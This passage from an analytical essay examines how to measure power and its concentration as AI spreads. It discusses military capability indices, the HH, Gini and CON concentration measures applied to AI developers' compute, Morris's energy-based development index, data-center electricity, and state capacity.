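But GDP per person has been a useful proxy partly because rich countries also tended to have skilled workers, competent officials and well-equipped armies. Machines could raise output without improving any of these. GDP also counts output where it is produced, even if the profits belong to a foreign company. A government can use a company's surplus only if it can tax or command the company. Part of the new output would have to pay for the electricity and replacement chips that keep the AI workers running.

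The formula also gives odd results when production no longer needs people. If a country loses half its population and output falls by half because it depends on human labor, the score halves, which seems sensible. But if machines keep output steady, the score doubles, as if the lost people had only been a burden. For an automated economy, a quadrupled score therefore looks like an artifact of the formula rather than a reasonable estimate of power gained. It would be safer to report output, population, and who owns the surplus separately.

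### Counting weapons instead

Net resources describe what a country could mobilize if it had time. Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that weapons are central to military power and that common measures include them only indirectly. Souva's measure covers 1865 to 2019 and counts major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva criticizes the common measures for limited surface validity, meaning that their scores do not always look plausible, but looking plausible is a less demanding standard than predicting who wins wars.

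A country's share of the world's military spending can differ greatly from its share of the world's weapons. According to the Modern War Institute's *How Do You Actually Measure Military Capability*, Russia had 4 percent of the world's military spending in 2015 but 9.1 percent of its military capabilities on the Military Equipment Index, which measures stocks of medium and heavy equipment. Saudi Arabia had more than 5 percent of the spending but only about 1 percent of the capabilities. Russia had inherited a huge Soviet arsenal, which is not counted in any single year's budget.

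Whether weapons or net resources better predict the outcome of a contest may depend on how long it lasts. In a short war, each side fights mostly with the weapons it already has, while in a rivalry lasting decades the richer side has time to build more.

A count of weapons would be slow to show the effects of AI. If an army installed better targeting software on the drones it already owned, the count would stay the same. If AI made a country richer, the count would change only after the government bought weapons with the money. The count also would not measure the power of an AI company, or of a leader who uses AI to dominate people in their own country.

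### Few wars and many causes

A small difference between two measures' success rates may mean little, because wars are rare. The Correlates of War project lists only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and some of these involved several countries on a side. Suppose one measure correctly predicts the winner in 48 of 60 bilateral wars and another in 45. Their success rates, 80 and 75 percent, differ by only three wars.

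The two measures would pick the same winner most of the time. Suppose they disagreed about nine wars, and the first measure was right in six of them. If the two measures were equally good, the first would still be right in six or more about a quarter of the time by chance. A gap of seven wars would be stronger evidence, but still not much.

Restricting the test to bilateral wars makes it clear who beat whom, but it leaves out both world wars, which changed the distribution of power more than most wars did. Using disputes increases the sample but tests something different, since a state that wins a confrontation over fishing boats might not win a war.

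States also choose which wars to fight. When one side is obviously stronger, the other often gives in. Czechoslovakia surrendered the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938 without fighting, so a test based on wars would not count that case in favor of a measure that correctly showed Germany's superiority. Wars are more likely to happen when the weaker side has some advantage that the measure leaves out, such as determination or a powerful ally. The test may therefore underrate good measures, and it measures little of the power that states exercise without fighting.

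Strategy and resolve also do not always cancel out. Russia's large stock of equipment did not bring a quick victory over Ukraine in 2022. If poor countries tend to fight for survival while rich ones fight for lesser aims, the poor countries' greater resolve will consistently make resources look less important than they are.

The DOE score is also limited because it is fitted to the outcomes it is supposed to explain. Tests on held-back disputes show that the models have not simply memorized those outcomes, but they may still rely on anything that happens to correlate with winning. That is acceptable if the score is used to control for expected outcomes in a study of something else. The score is less useful for explaining why one side won, or for predicting what would happen if a government bought more of some resource.

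A measure could also perform well on one test and poorly on another. Many studies examine when conflict begins rather than who wins it, and the measure that best predicts who would win a fight may not be the best predictor of who starts one.

*The Balance of Power and War* shows how much a study's design can affect its findings. Using the CINC and data from 1816 to 2014, it first tests which state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, and finds that the stronger one is. It then tests only whether a confrontation began, regardless of who started it, and finds that a greater imbalance of power goes with less conflict. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, with the first supporting the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace and the second supporting power transition theory. But both results can be true if unequal pairs rarely have confrontations and the stronger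 state usually starts the ones they do have.

The effect of power was also small in both versions. In the first, the coefficient on the logarithm of the power ratio is 0.0843, so doubling one state's power relative to the other's multiplies the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 1.06. Contiguity, which mostly means a shared border, multiplies those odds by about 23. The chapter adds that the available power measures are strongly correlated, so the choice between them is unlikely to change most results by much, though Carroll and Kenkel's replications suggest that it sometimes does.

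### A resource with no history

These tests all depend on a record of past contests, and no such record exists for AI. If neither side in any past war had AI chips, a formula that gave chips a weight of zero would predict the same winners as one that gave them a weight of 100, so more data on old wars would not help. Armies have used AI in some recent wars, but too few to separate its effect from those of money, allies and geography.

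The learned scores need many examples. Carroll's *Fighting in the Shadow of Intervention* applies a similar method to expectations that outsiders will intervene in a civil war, and trains its models on 190 civil war onsets between 1946 and 2014. No comparable set of cases exists for contests over AI, so anyone testing the weight an index gives to compute has to look for substitutes.

Wargames, which Kitchen recommends, have one great advantage. The organizers can play the same crisis with and without an AI advantage, which real history never allows, and so estimate both probabilities in Dahl's subtraction. Suppose the opposing team backs down in 12 of 20 games when the other side has the advantage and in 7 of 20 when it does not. The estimated power is then

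M = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

But with so few games, the margin of error is about 0.30 either way, so the true effect could be zero. More games would reduce this error, but they would not fix a more serious problem, which is that someone has to decide in advance what the AI can do. If the rules let it find every submarine, the side that has it will probably win. The game then measures how people respond to an assumed capability, not whether a given number of chips would produce it. Because nobody dies if they are wrong, players may also take risks that real leaders would avoid.

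Computer simulations are easier to repeat, but they depend even more on their assumptions. *National Power as Network Flow* (2022) uses wealth as a proxy for power and models trade and military force as flows of power between countries, with parameters based on data from 1995 to 2020. The model can be used to explore hypothetical choices. Its approach could also be extended to companies and other non-state actors, which most measures of national power leave out. But the paper acknowledges that many outside factors affect wealth, and that wealth and power are not equivalent. Adding AI would require assuming how it produces wealth or military strength, and the simulation could only show the consequences of that assumption.

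Commercial disputes have real stakes and are probably much more common than wars. An analyst could record who gave way when an AI developer disagreed with a government, a cloud provider or a large customer, and check whether the side with more compute tended to win. This would at least include companies in the test. However, many settlements are secret, and the outcome may depend on a contract or a judge. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, the government could use its legal authority, which a count of chips doesn't measure. Success in such disputes would also reveal little about power in a military crisis.

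Bargaining over export controls is closer to what governments mean by national power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has restricted exports of rare earths and other materials that American manufacturers need. An analyst could record what each side demanded and what it got. But there are only a few such episodes, mostly between the same two countries, and each depends on the one before. Governments also hide their real aims and trade concessions on chips for concessions on something else, so it is often unclear who won. And if China wins a relaxation of the controls, it can buy more chips, so an analyst who measures its holdings afterward could mistake the chips it gained by winning for the reason it won.

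Commercial disputes and export-control bargaining would provide better evidence if index makers published their predictions before each contest ended, along with a rule for deciding who had won. They could not then adjust the weights to fit the result. An analyst would still need about 85 clear and independent cases for a four-in-five chance of showing that the measure was better than a coin toss, assuming the side with the higher score really won 65 percent of the time. At ten cases a year, collecting them would take more than eight years.

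## Turning shares into a measure of concentration

Tests against wars compare two sides at a time. To find out whether power is concentrating, an analyst has to compare all the actors at once, which a list of their shares does not do by itself. The gap between shares is an obvious measure for two actors, but with three it is hard to say which of these divisions, all with the same leading share, is the most unequal: 70, 20 and 10 percent; 70, 30 and 0; or 70, 15 and 15.

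In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), Singer and the political scientist James Lee Ray sought a single figure for how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. The number of major powers varied between five and eight over that period, which caused most of the difficulty.

### Four criteria and three formulas

Ray and Singer set four criteria for a measure of concentration. It should run from 0 to 1, so that scores are easy to compare. It should rise when some of a lower-ranked actor's share moves to a higher-ranked one, and fall when the reverse happens. It should reflect every actor's share. It should also respond to a change in the number of actors in a way that suits the research question.

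The last criterion is hard to meet because the right response varies from case to case. Suppose one country owns 90 percent of the military aircraft in a region of three countries, and keeps that share when two more countries join the region. A fifth of the countries now own what a third owned before, which looks like more concentration. But if two firms enter a market of three, most economists would see less concentration, even if the largest firm still has 90 percent of the sales.

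Economists usually measure the concentration of an industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HH), the sum of the squared shares:

HH = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

where N is the number of actors. HH is also the probability that two units of the resource, picked at random, belong to the same actor. Its maximum is 1, but its minimum is 1/N, so three equal actors score 0.33 and ten equal actors score 0.10. Squaring makes small actors almost invisible. A share of 20 percent adds 0.04 to the index and a share of 1 percent adds only 0.0001.

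The Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, starts from a graph called the Lorenz curve. The analyst lines up the actors from smallest to largest and plots how much of the total the bottom 10 percent hold, the bottom 20 percent, and so on. Under perfect equality the plot is a straight diagonal. The Gini index is the area between the diagonal and the actual curve, as a fraction of the whole area under the diagonal. If s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the second largest and so on, this works out as

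Gini = 1 + 1/N − (2/N) × (1s₁ + 2s₂ + … + Ns_N)

The Gini index is 0 when all shares are equal, and its maximum for N actors is 1 − 1/N. If one actor holds everything, the index is therefore 0.5 when there are two actors and 0.8 when there are five.

Ray and Singer's own index, CON, compares the spread of the shares with the widest spread possible for that number of actors. It is the standard deviation of the shares divided by its maximum, which simplifies to

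CON = √[(HH − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

When shares are equal, HH is 1/N, so the top of the fraction is the excess over equality and the bottom is the largest excess possible with N actors. CON therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, match each value of CON to a division between two actors in which the larger one holds a share of (1 + CON)/2. A score of 0.4, for example, corresponds to a split of 70 to 30.

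### When actors join, split or leave

Ray and Singer tested HH on a case in which five actors start with 20 percent each and drop to 19.8 percent when ten others join with 0.1 percent each. The table gives the Gini index and CON for the same case and adds another of Ray and Singer's examples, in which four actors each split into two equal halves.

| Case | HH | Gini | CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal actors | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
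| The same five and ten tiny ones | 0.196 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Four actors with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| The same four, each split in half | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Adding the ten tiny actors lowers HH slightly, because the five large ones lose 1 percent of the total. Gini and CON rise sharply, because a third of the actors now hold nearly everything. Ray and Singer preferred to treat this kind of change as a rise in concentration when studying international politics. The splits halve HH, lower CON by about a third and leave Gini unchanged, so Gini would be a poor guide to whether breaking up large companies had spread power.

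CON is sensitive to tiny actors, so analysts have to decide which ones to count. Taagepera and Ray ask whether Austria between 1939 and 1944 was a state with no power or not a state, and whether a workshop that makes five specialty cars a year belongs to the car industry, and they regard such questions as unresolved. The Pardee Center's *IP Equations* documents a model of world trends that normally counts a country as a great power if it has at least 5 percent of world power. In the model's standard forecast, Japan soon drops below that line, and the concentration score jumps. Suppose four powers have 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent, which gives a CON of 0.29. If the smallest slips just below the cutoff and the analyst recalculates the shares of the other three, CON falls to 0.14, although the distribution of power has barely changed. To avoid such jumps, the modelers added a version in which a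 country gains or loses great-power status gradually.

CON also has a weakness that matters more for companies than for great powers. It is 0 whenever all shares are equal, so two equal firms score the same as a hundred equal firms. If an industry shrank from five equal firms to two, CON would stay at 0, while HH would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Customers, workers and governments would have good reason to care about the drop in the number of firms.

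### Five AI developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using in December 2025. Compute is the capacity of specialized chips to train and run AI systems. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, and bases its estimates partly on the companies' power capacity and financial filings.

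| Developer | Estimate (thousands) | 90% range (thousands) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% |

The squared shares add up to 0.222, so

CON = √[(0.222 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)] = 0.17

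This is close to equality and matches a two-way split of about 58 to 42. The Gini index is similar, at 0.19.

All five developers are American, so grouping the same compute by home country gives the United States 100 percent and makes CON 1. Only the definition of an actor has changed. This result is partly an artifact of Epoch AI's list, which includes no Chinese developers. Segal's figures for the world's AI chip clusters, 75 percent American and 15 percent Chinese, give a better idea of the balance between countries. CON would be 0.63 if one other country had the remaining 10 percent, and 0.74 if eight countries shared it equally. AI compute in 2025 was thus very unevenly divided among countries, even though the leading American developers had fairly similar shares.

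The uncertainty in the estimates is large compared with the developers' score. Choosing values within the published ranges to make the five developers as equal as possible lowers CON to 0.09. Giving Google DeepMind its highest value and the others their lowest raises it to 0.32. The errors are unlikely to combine in either of these ways, so the plausible range is narrower. Even so, a rise from 0.17 to 0.20 the following year would be weak evidence that compute had become more concentrated. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because Epoch AI does not know exactly how their parent companies divide compute between the AI labs and other uses.

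Leaving out smaller developers could matter even more. If ten others each used 50,000 H100-equivalents, CON would rise to 0.36, higher than any value the published ranges allow for the original five, while HH would fall from 0.22 to 0.19. If instead SpaceXAI closed and nobody took over its chips, CON would fall from 0.17 to 0.13 because the remaining four are more alike, even though there would be one fewer competitor. HH would rise to 0.26. For a small group of companies, HH seems the safer choice if the analyst also publishes the shares and keeps the same rule for which companies to include. CON is more useful for comparing unevenness across groups of different sizes.

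### Concentration and war

Ray and Singer designed CON to test whether concentration of power among the great powers is associated with war. Some theorists hold that an even balance keeps the peace because no state can safely make large demands. Others hold that a clearly dominant state keeps the peace because it can get what it wants without fighting and weaker states would be foolish to resist.

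The 1972 study by Singer, Bremer and Stuckey applied CON to the major powers' shares of the CINC's resources. It found support for both schools, since an even distribution went with less war in the nineteenth century and a concentrated one went with less war in the twentieth. Wayman later measured concentration about every five years and compared it with the nation-months of war (one country at war for one month) in the next five years. To keep the world wars from distorting the scores, Wayman used readings from 1913, 1938 and 1946 in place of 1915, 1940 and 1945. Concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War.

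Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, lists other studies, some of which found that an even distribution of power was more peaceful, some that an uneven one was, and some no significant relation. They did not all test the same thing, because some compared pairs of states rather than the whole group of great powers. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that war was most frequent at middling levels of concentration. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depended on the level of the other. A single score can hide this because very different combinations of the two can produce the same CON. According to the Pardee Center, Mansfield considered the analysis valid only for scores between 0.202 and 0.417. The scores for AI developers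 and for countries' AI compute both fall outside that range, so the analysis could not be applied to them even if AI compute had the same effects as military power.

Powell's own model suggests why the results conflict. Two states bargain over a territory, and either can go to war instead of making a deal. The stronger one state is, the more it demands, but the more willing the other is to accept any particular demand. The risk of war depends on the mismatch between the share each state holds and the share it could expect to win by force. Suppose a state holds 40 percent of the territory and has a 0.7 probability of winning all of it in a war. On average, war would bring it 70 percent, so it gains by fighting unless its losses from the war exceed 30 percent of the territory's value. If it already held 70 percent, it could expect only the losses. The distribution of power is the same in both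 cases, so any index of concentration would have the same value in both, even though the risk of war differs. The model covers only two states whose relative power is fixed, so it is at best a partial explanation for a system of five to eight.

Ray returned to the question almost four decades after the original study, in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010). The paper notes that a recent book had called CON the single most potent predictor of conflict between states. It concludes that the evidence is inconsistent and that the theories linking CON to conflict tend to be implausible or illogical. Ray and Bentley argue that researchers needed better reasons for putting CON into their models, and they do not blame the index itself. Their conclusion seems fair, even though Ray might be expected to defend an index he helped invent, because several of the conflicting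 studies did not use CON. Anyone who treats a rising CON score for AI compute as a danger sign needs to explain how the concentration would cause harm.

### What a formula for shares leaves out

Like the CINC, CON does not change when all the actors grow at the same rate, even though the absolute gaps between them widen. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If all five developers had grown at that rate, the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI would have grown from about 66,000 H100-equivalents to more than 1.1 million, while CON stayed at 0.17. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Absolute size also matters in the study of war. Hegre (2008) argues in *Gravitating toward War* that larger and more powerful countries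 have more ability and more incentive to fight.

A small change in shares also changes CON only slightly, even when it may have large consequences. Three actors with 49, 26 and 25 percent have a CON of 0.24, and three with 51, 25 and 24 percent have a CON of 0.27. If winning outright takes a majority of the resource, only the leader in the second group can impose its will. Wayman used such a threshold, classing the major powers as bipolar when the top two held more than half of their combined capabilities. Three-quarters of the wars that broke out below the threshold were large, including both world wars, and three-quarters of those above it were small. The five AI developers would count as bipolar by this test, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 54 percent of the group's compute, even though CON puts the group close to equality. Nobody knows whether AI has a decisive threshold,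 or whether it would be a share of compute, an absolute amount or a lead in time.

Alliances can change the balance of power even when no compute changes hands. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic acted as one, they would have 45 percent of the five developers' compute, and CON for the resulting four actors would be 0.31. Cooperation can also restrain a leader, and more coalitions could form to block any one state when there are more states and capability is distributed more evenly. CON does not measure which alliances exist. Wayman found a correlation of only 0.12 between CON and a measure of how far the major powers' alliances had divided them into blocs.

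Dependence is harder to correct for, and it can make a large share less valuable than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic used 48 percent of the five developers' compute but owned very little of the hardware. They rented the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX has also begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI developer. If a supplier could cut off a customer at short notice, some of the customer's power, as measured by CON, would belong to the supplier. The customer would keep more of that power if it had a long, enforceable contract or could turn to several rival suppliers with spare chips.

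## Energy use as a measure of power

In Kitchen's view, formulas for national power lack a common unit, and energy seems to offer one. Feeding an army, smelting steel and running computer chips all take energy, and an analyst can express all of it in kilocalories or watt-hours. If societies can do only as much as their energy allows, a single measure of energy might replace the list of resources in those formulas.

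### White's law and Morris's index

The American anthropologist Leslie White made the best-known case for this idea. White's law, which Freitas (1979) quotes in *Xenology*, holds that culture evolves as people harness more energy per head each year, or as they put that energy to work more efficiently, if other factors stay the same. Wikipedia's *White's law* gives it as a formula:

C = E × T

In White's formula, C = E × T, C is the degree of cultural development, E is the energy each person uses in a year, and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. Doubling the efficiency of a society's tools therefore raises its cultural development as much as doubling its energy use per person. White still considered energy the basic factor, because having more of it leads people to improve their tools. The formula is hard to test, since cultural development has no natural unit. Efficiency is also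 much harder to measure than energy, so people can easily end up measuring energy use alone.

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris built an index that puts energy first but also uses other measures. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) scores East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE to try to explain why the West came to dominate the world. He defines social development as a group's "ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done". At each date he compares only the most developed region, or core, on each side. The Western core began in southwestern Asia and had moved to the United States by 2000, while the Eastern core began in China and later included Japan.

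The index measures four traits. For each trait, the side that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and all other scores are proportional to that.

| Trait | Basis of the score | West, 1800 | East, 1800 | West, 2000 | East, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | Food, fuel and raw materials per person | 41.4 | 39.2 | 250 | 113.3 |
| Organization | Population of the largest city | 8.4 | 10.3 | 156.4 | 250 |
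| War-making capacity | Estimate of destructive power | 0.5 | 0.1 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Information technology | Literacy and numeracy, times the reach of the media | 0.3 | 0.1 | 250 | 189 |
| Total | | 50.6 | 49.8 | 906.4 | 564.8 |

Energy and city size are the simplest to score. The West scores 250 points for energy in 2000, when Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day. The East scores about 113, because the Japanese captured about 104,000, or 45 percent as much. A city of a million people, such as ancient Rome, scores 9.4 points.

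Morris's measure of war-making capacity depends on judgment. He considers the number of fighters, the range and force of their weapons, and how fast an army can move and supply itself, and estimates how many times more destructive one period's forces were than another's. For example, a modern M16 rifle can fire 700 to 950 rounds a minute, while the British Lee-Enfield of 1895 normally fired 20 to 30. After also allowing for artillery, ships and aircraft, Morris put the West's capacity in 2000 at 50 times its level in 1900, a figure he called a "guesstimate".

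For information technology, he gives half a point for each percent of men who can read, write and calculate well, and less for each percent with lower skills. He then adds a score for women, which he estimates as a fraction of the men's, and multiplies the sum by a factor for the speed and reach of the media. In the West in 2000, men and women scored 50 each and the factor was 2.5, which gives a total of 250. Japan in 1900 had 30 points for skills but a factor of only 0.01, because its media were mostly pre-electrical, so its total was 0.3.

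The four traits have equal nominal weights, but energy made up 82 percent of the Western score in 1800 and 28 percent in 2000. For most of history the index is therefore close to a measure of energy per person, and Morris shows that energy alone would give much the same East-West pattern. He kept the other traits because their link to energy changed after the industrial revolution. In White's terms, T began to matter much more than E during the twentieth century, when Western energy capture per person rose 2.5-fold by Morris's estimates, while war-making capacity rose 50-fold and information technology almost 80-fold.

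According to the index, the West led from the end of the Ice Age until 541 CE, the East led until 1773, and the West has led since. That puts the West ahead for 92.5 percent of the period. Morris concludes that neither side had a permanent advantage and that the West's lead was not a recent accident.

### How wrong can the scores be?

The evidence for ancient energy use is thin. Morris started from estimates for six types of society that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971. Cook gave no sources, and Morris adjusted his estimates using archaeology and comparisons with better-documented societies. Morris accepts that the scores are wrong, and tests whether the errors matter by raising all the scores on one side by a fixed percentage and lowering all those on the other. With errors of 10 percent, each side still leads for part of the period, although in one version the share of time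 the West leads falls from 92.5 to 56 percent. Errors of 20 percent would overturn his conclusions, but Morris rules them out because they imply absurd results, such as the Roman Empire being almost as developed as Japan in 1900.

This is a good defense of the broad pattern, but it rests on what historians already find plausible, much like Kitchen's "smell test". It also does not support the exact dates. In 1800 the West's score was less than 2 percent above the East's, so an error far smaller than 10 percent could shift by decades the date when the West overtook the East.

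The scores for war-making and information technology are even less certain. Morris writes that a ratio of 100 to 1 between Western war-making capacity in 2000 and 1900 is probably just as plausible as his 50 to 1. He argues that the choice hardly matters because all the earlier scores are tiny. Halving the West's 5 war-making points for 1900 would lower its total of 170 by only 2.5.

That answer works for the past but not for a technology that is still growing. In a review of Morris's later book, *The Measure of Civilization*, the blogger Peter (2015) objects that these two traits are insignificant until about 1900 and then rise so fast that they may soon be all that counts. Moving the base year shows how serious this problem is. Suppose Morris had given 250 points to the highest score on each trait in 1900 instead of 2000. With the same data, the totals for 2000 would be about 33,300 for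 the West and 16,700 for the East. Energy would make up 2 percent of the Western total, and the West would have 2.0 times the East's score instead of 1.6 times.

Morris met the same difficulty when he considered Moore's law, the rule that the cost-effectiveness of computing doubles about every 18 months. If he had applied it to information technology and worked backward from the Western score of 250 points in 2000, the score would have fallen to the lowest measurable value before he reached 1970. He thought it ridiculous to treat the computers of the moon landings as too primitive to measure, so he chose a much slower rate of growth. Anyone who adds AI compute to a broad index faces a similar choice with no neutral option.

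A development score also does not measure relative power, although Morris's definition includes the ability to extend power over other communities and he uses the scores to explain Western domination. His score for the East in 2000 combines an energy score from Japan with a war-making score from China, two states that do not act as one or pool their resources. Higher development did not always bring victory either. The Eastern core had the highest score in the world in 1200, but the Mongols had conquered all of China by 1279.

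Morris replies in part that the index only shows the pattern that needs explaining. He also accepts that military capacity depends on the enemy and the terrain. This seems right, and it means that the index cannot show who would prevail in a dispute. It measures what the most advanced societies of a period could do, which is closer to capability than to power.

### Coal and the industrial state

The CINC counts a state's total energy consumption rather than its consumption per person. Total consumption is a better indicator of national capability. Iceland uses more energy per person than the United States, largely because its cheap electricity attracts aluminum smelters, but it is less powerful.

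Greig and Enterline explain the choice in terms of industry. A state that consumes more energy can support more manufacturing and a larger economy, and so has more potential wealth and influence. They calculate consumption as

Consumption = production + imports − exports − additions to stocks

so oil that Saudi Arabia sells to Japan counts for Japan. They convert coal, oil, natural gas and electricity into tons of good black coal. Brown coal is a weaker fuel, and a ton of it counts as anything from 0.25 tons in Australia to 0.7 tons in Thailand. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents apply the same idea to chips of different quality.

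The component leaves out wood, peat and animal waste, which Greig and Enterline consider too minor to count as industrial sources. These sources were important in everyday life, however. Morris estimates that each person in the Western core captured 38,000 kilocalories per day in 1800, of which fossil fuels supplied only 7,000 and wood, fibers and other plant and animal materials supplied 25,000. Leaving out wood, peat and animal waste still makes sense for a measure of industrial strength, because coal powered the factories, railways and steamships that equipped armies, and household wood fires contributed little. Before the First World War, coal was also the main source of commercial energy in every state.

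Many of the early energy figures are assumptions. If a state's first recorded consumption was 10,000 tons or less, the project entered zero for all earlier years, so Spain's figure is zero for every year before 1831. If the first figure was higher, the project estimated the earlier years from the growth pattern of a similar country. Russia's figures for 1816 to 1859, for instance, follow the growth of Austria-Hungary's consumption.

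Energy use was a good proxy for national power in the industrial age because a large share of a country's energy went to the activities that made it strong. Armies needed steel, steel needed coal, and a country that doubled its heavy industry burned noticeably more fuel. So far, AI does not have this relationship with national energy use.

### Data centers in the national total

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency, which projects about 1,000 TWh by 2030. AI facilities account for roughly three-quarters of the projected increase. The world generates roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year and uses about 180,000 TWh of primary energy, which is the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion.

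| | 2025 | 2030 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center electricity | 485 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| Share of current world electricity | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Share of current primary energy, counting only the electricity | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Share of current primary energy, counting fuel burned at 40% efficiency | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last row is an upper estimate, since it assumes that every data center runs on fossil fuel and that power plants lose 60 percent of the energy as heat.

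A country could host the whole world's expansion in data centers and its CINC score would barely change. If a country that uses 16 percent of the world's primary energy built all the new data centers and nothing else changed, the extra 515 TWh of electricity would take about 1,290 TWh of fuel to generate. The country's share of world energy use would rise from 16.0 to 16.6 percent. Its CINC score would rise by a sixth of that increase, or 0.001, which is less than 1 percent of the American score in 2007.

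Other changes would easily hide the effect. If a recession or a mild winter cut the same country's energy use by 5 percent, the drop would be 1,440 TWh of fuel, more than all the new data centers had added. A national energy total therefore fails as a measure, because it hardly responds to AI but responds strongly to unrelated factors.

Total energy use is even less useful for detecting a shift of power toward companies. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use about 17 TWh, less than 0.06 percent of the world's electricity. Epoch AI reports that the company served around a billion users with roughly half of its compute.

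### From gigawatts to compute

Measuring only the electricity used for AI excludes heating, transport and steelmaking, which account for far more of a country's total energy use. It still doesn't account for White's T, the efficiency with which energy is used, because a gigawatt does not always supply the same amount of compute. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years, so its record shows how compute per gigawatt has changed.

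| End of year | Power (GW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Compute per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | about 1,700,000 | 895,000 |

Power rose 9.5-fold in two years and compute per gigawatt rose about 1.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in compute, just as White multiplied E by T:

9.5 × 1.7 ≈ 16

OpenAI's compute doubled about four times, and extra power accounts for a little more than three of those doublings, so over this short period power was a fair guide to how fast the company's compute grew.

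The 1.7-fold rise is approximate, because a reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Rounding alone means the true rise could be between 1.3-fold and 2.2-fold. Epoch AI also uses the power figures to estimate the number of chips, so the two columns are not independent measurements.

Computing capacity is also growing faster than power capacity at the largest single sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every 7 months. At those rates, compute per unit of power grows about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 1.3-fold for OpenAI. The somewhat faster rate is unsurprising, because record sites tend to have the newest chips while a company's whole fleet includes older ones.

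If compute per unit of power kept growing 1.3-fold a year, a gigawatt would support about 14 times as much compute after ten years. A country whose AI power use stayed flat could therefore greatly increase its compute just by replacing old chips. Two countries using equal power for AI could also have very unequal compute if one of them could not buy the best chips. H100-equivalents do not account for software improvements, which let the same chips do more.

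### What energy can still show

Electricity sets an upper limit on compute, since chips cannot run without power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states and measures a country's AI power partly by its total computing capacity. In the model, electricity can limit that capacity, as can chips, water and skilled workers. A country with plenty of chips may grow for a while and then stall because it cannot power any more. The model has no numbers yet, but at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, with chips like those it had at the end of 2025, a country with 2 GW to spare for AI could run about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, however many it bought. Better chips would raise the limit, so an analyst has to recalculate it every year or so.

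Large power use is also hard to hide. A company can keep its chip purchases secret, but a site that draws as much power as a small city needs buildings, cooling equipment and a grid connection. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. This tracking is useful when a government or company has reason to understate how much compute it has. But it misses more than half of AI compute, and smaller sites are harder to find. Satellite images also cannot show who is renting the chips or what is running on them.

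Finally, energy helps forecast where compute can grow. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, so permits and construction give some warning of new capacity. Whether the sites open on time depends partly on the local grid. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency warned that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and that some will never be built. An analyst who counted only announcements or chip orders would overestimate growth in those places and underestimate it in places with spare power and quick grid connections.

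## Measuring what governments can carry out

The CINC leaves out how effective a country's institutions are. Two countries that are equal on all six of its components, from population to military spending, get the same score even if one government finds its taxpayers, enforces its laws and repairs its roads while the other issues decrees that few people outside the capital obey. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity. They have tried to measure it with tax records, ratings by experts and citizens, and statistical models that combine many indicators.

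### Infrastructural power

Much work on state capacity starts from a distinction that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984). Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to penetrate society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. An ancient emperor had the despotic power to have a courtier killed on a whim, but lacked the infrastructural power to tax every villager's wages. Modern democratic governments tax wages every month, though they cannot lawfully kill their critics.

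Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, base their measure of state capacity on infrastructural power and leave out despotic power, which they regard as a feature of the political regime. This lets them compare democracies with dictatorships, but it seriously limits the measure's use for studying the concentration of power within a state. If a president used AI surveillance to escape the control of parliament and the courts, despotic power would grow, but the state capacity score might not change.

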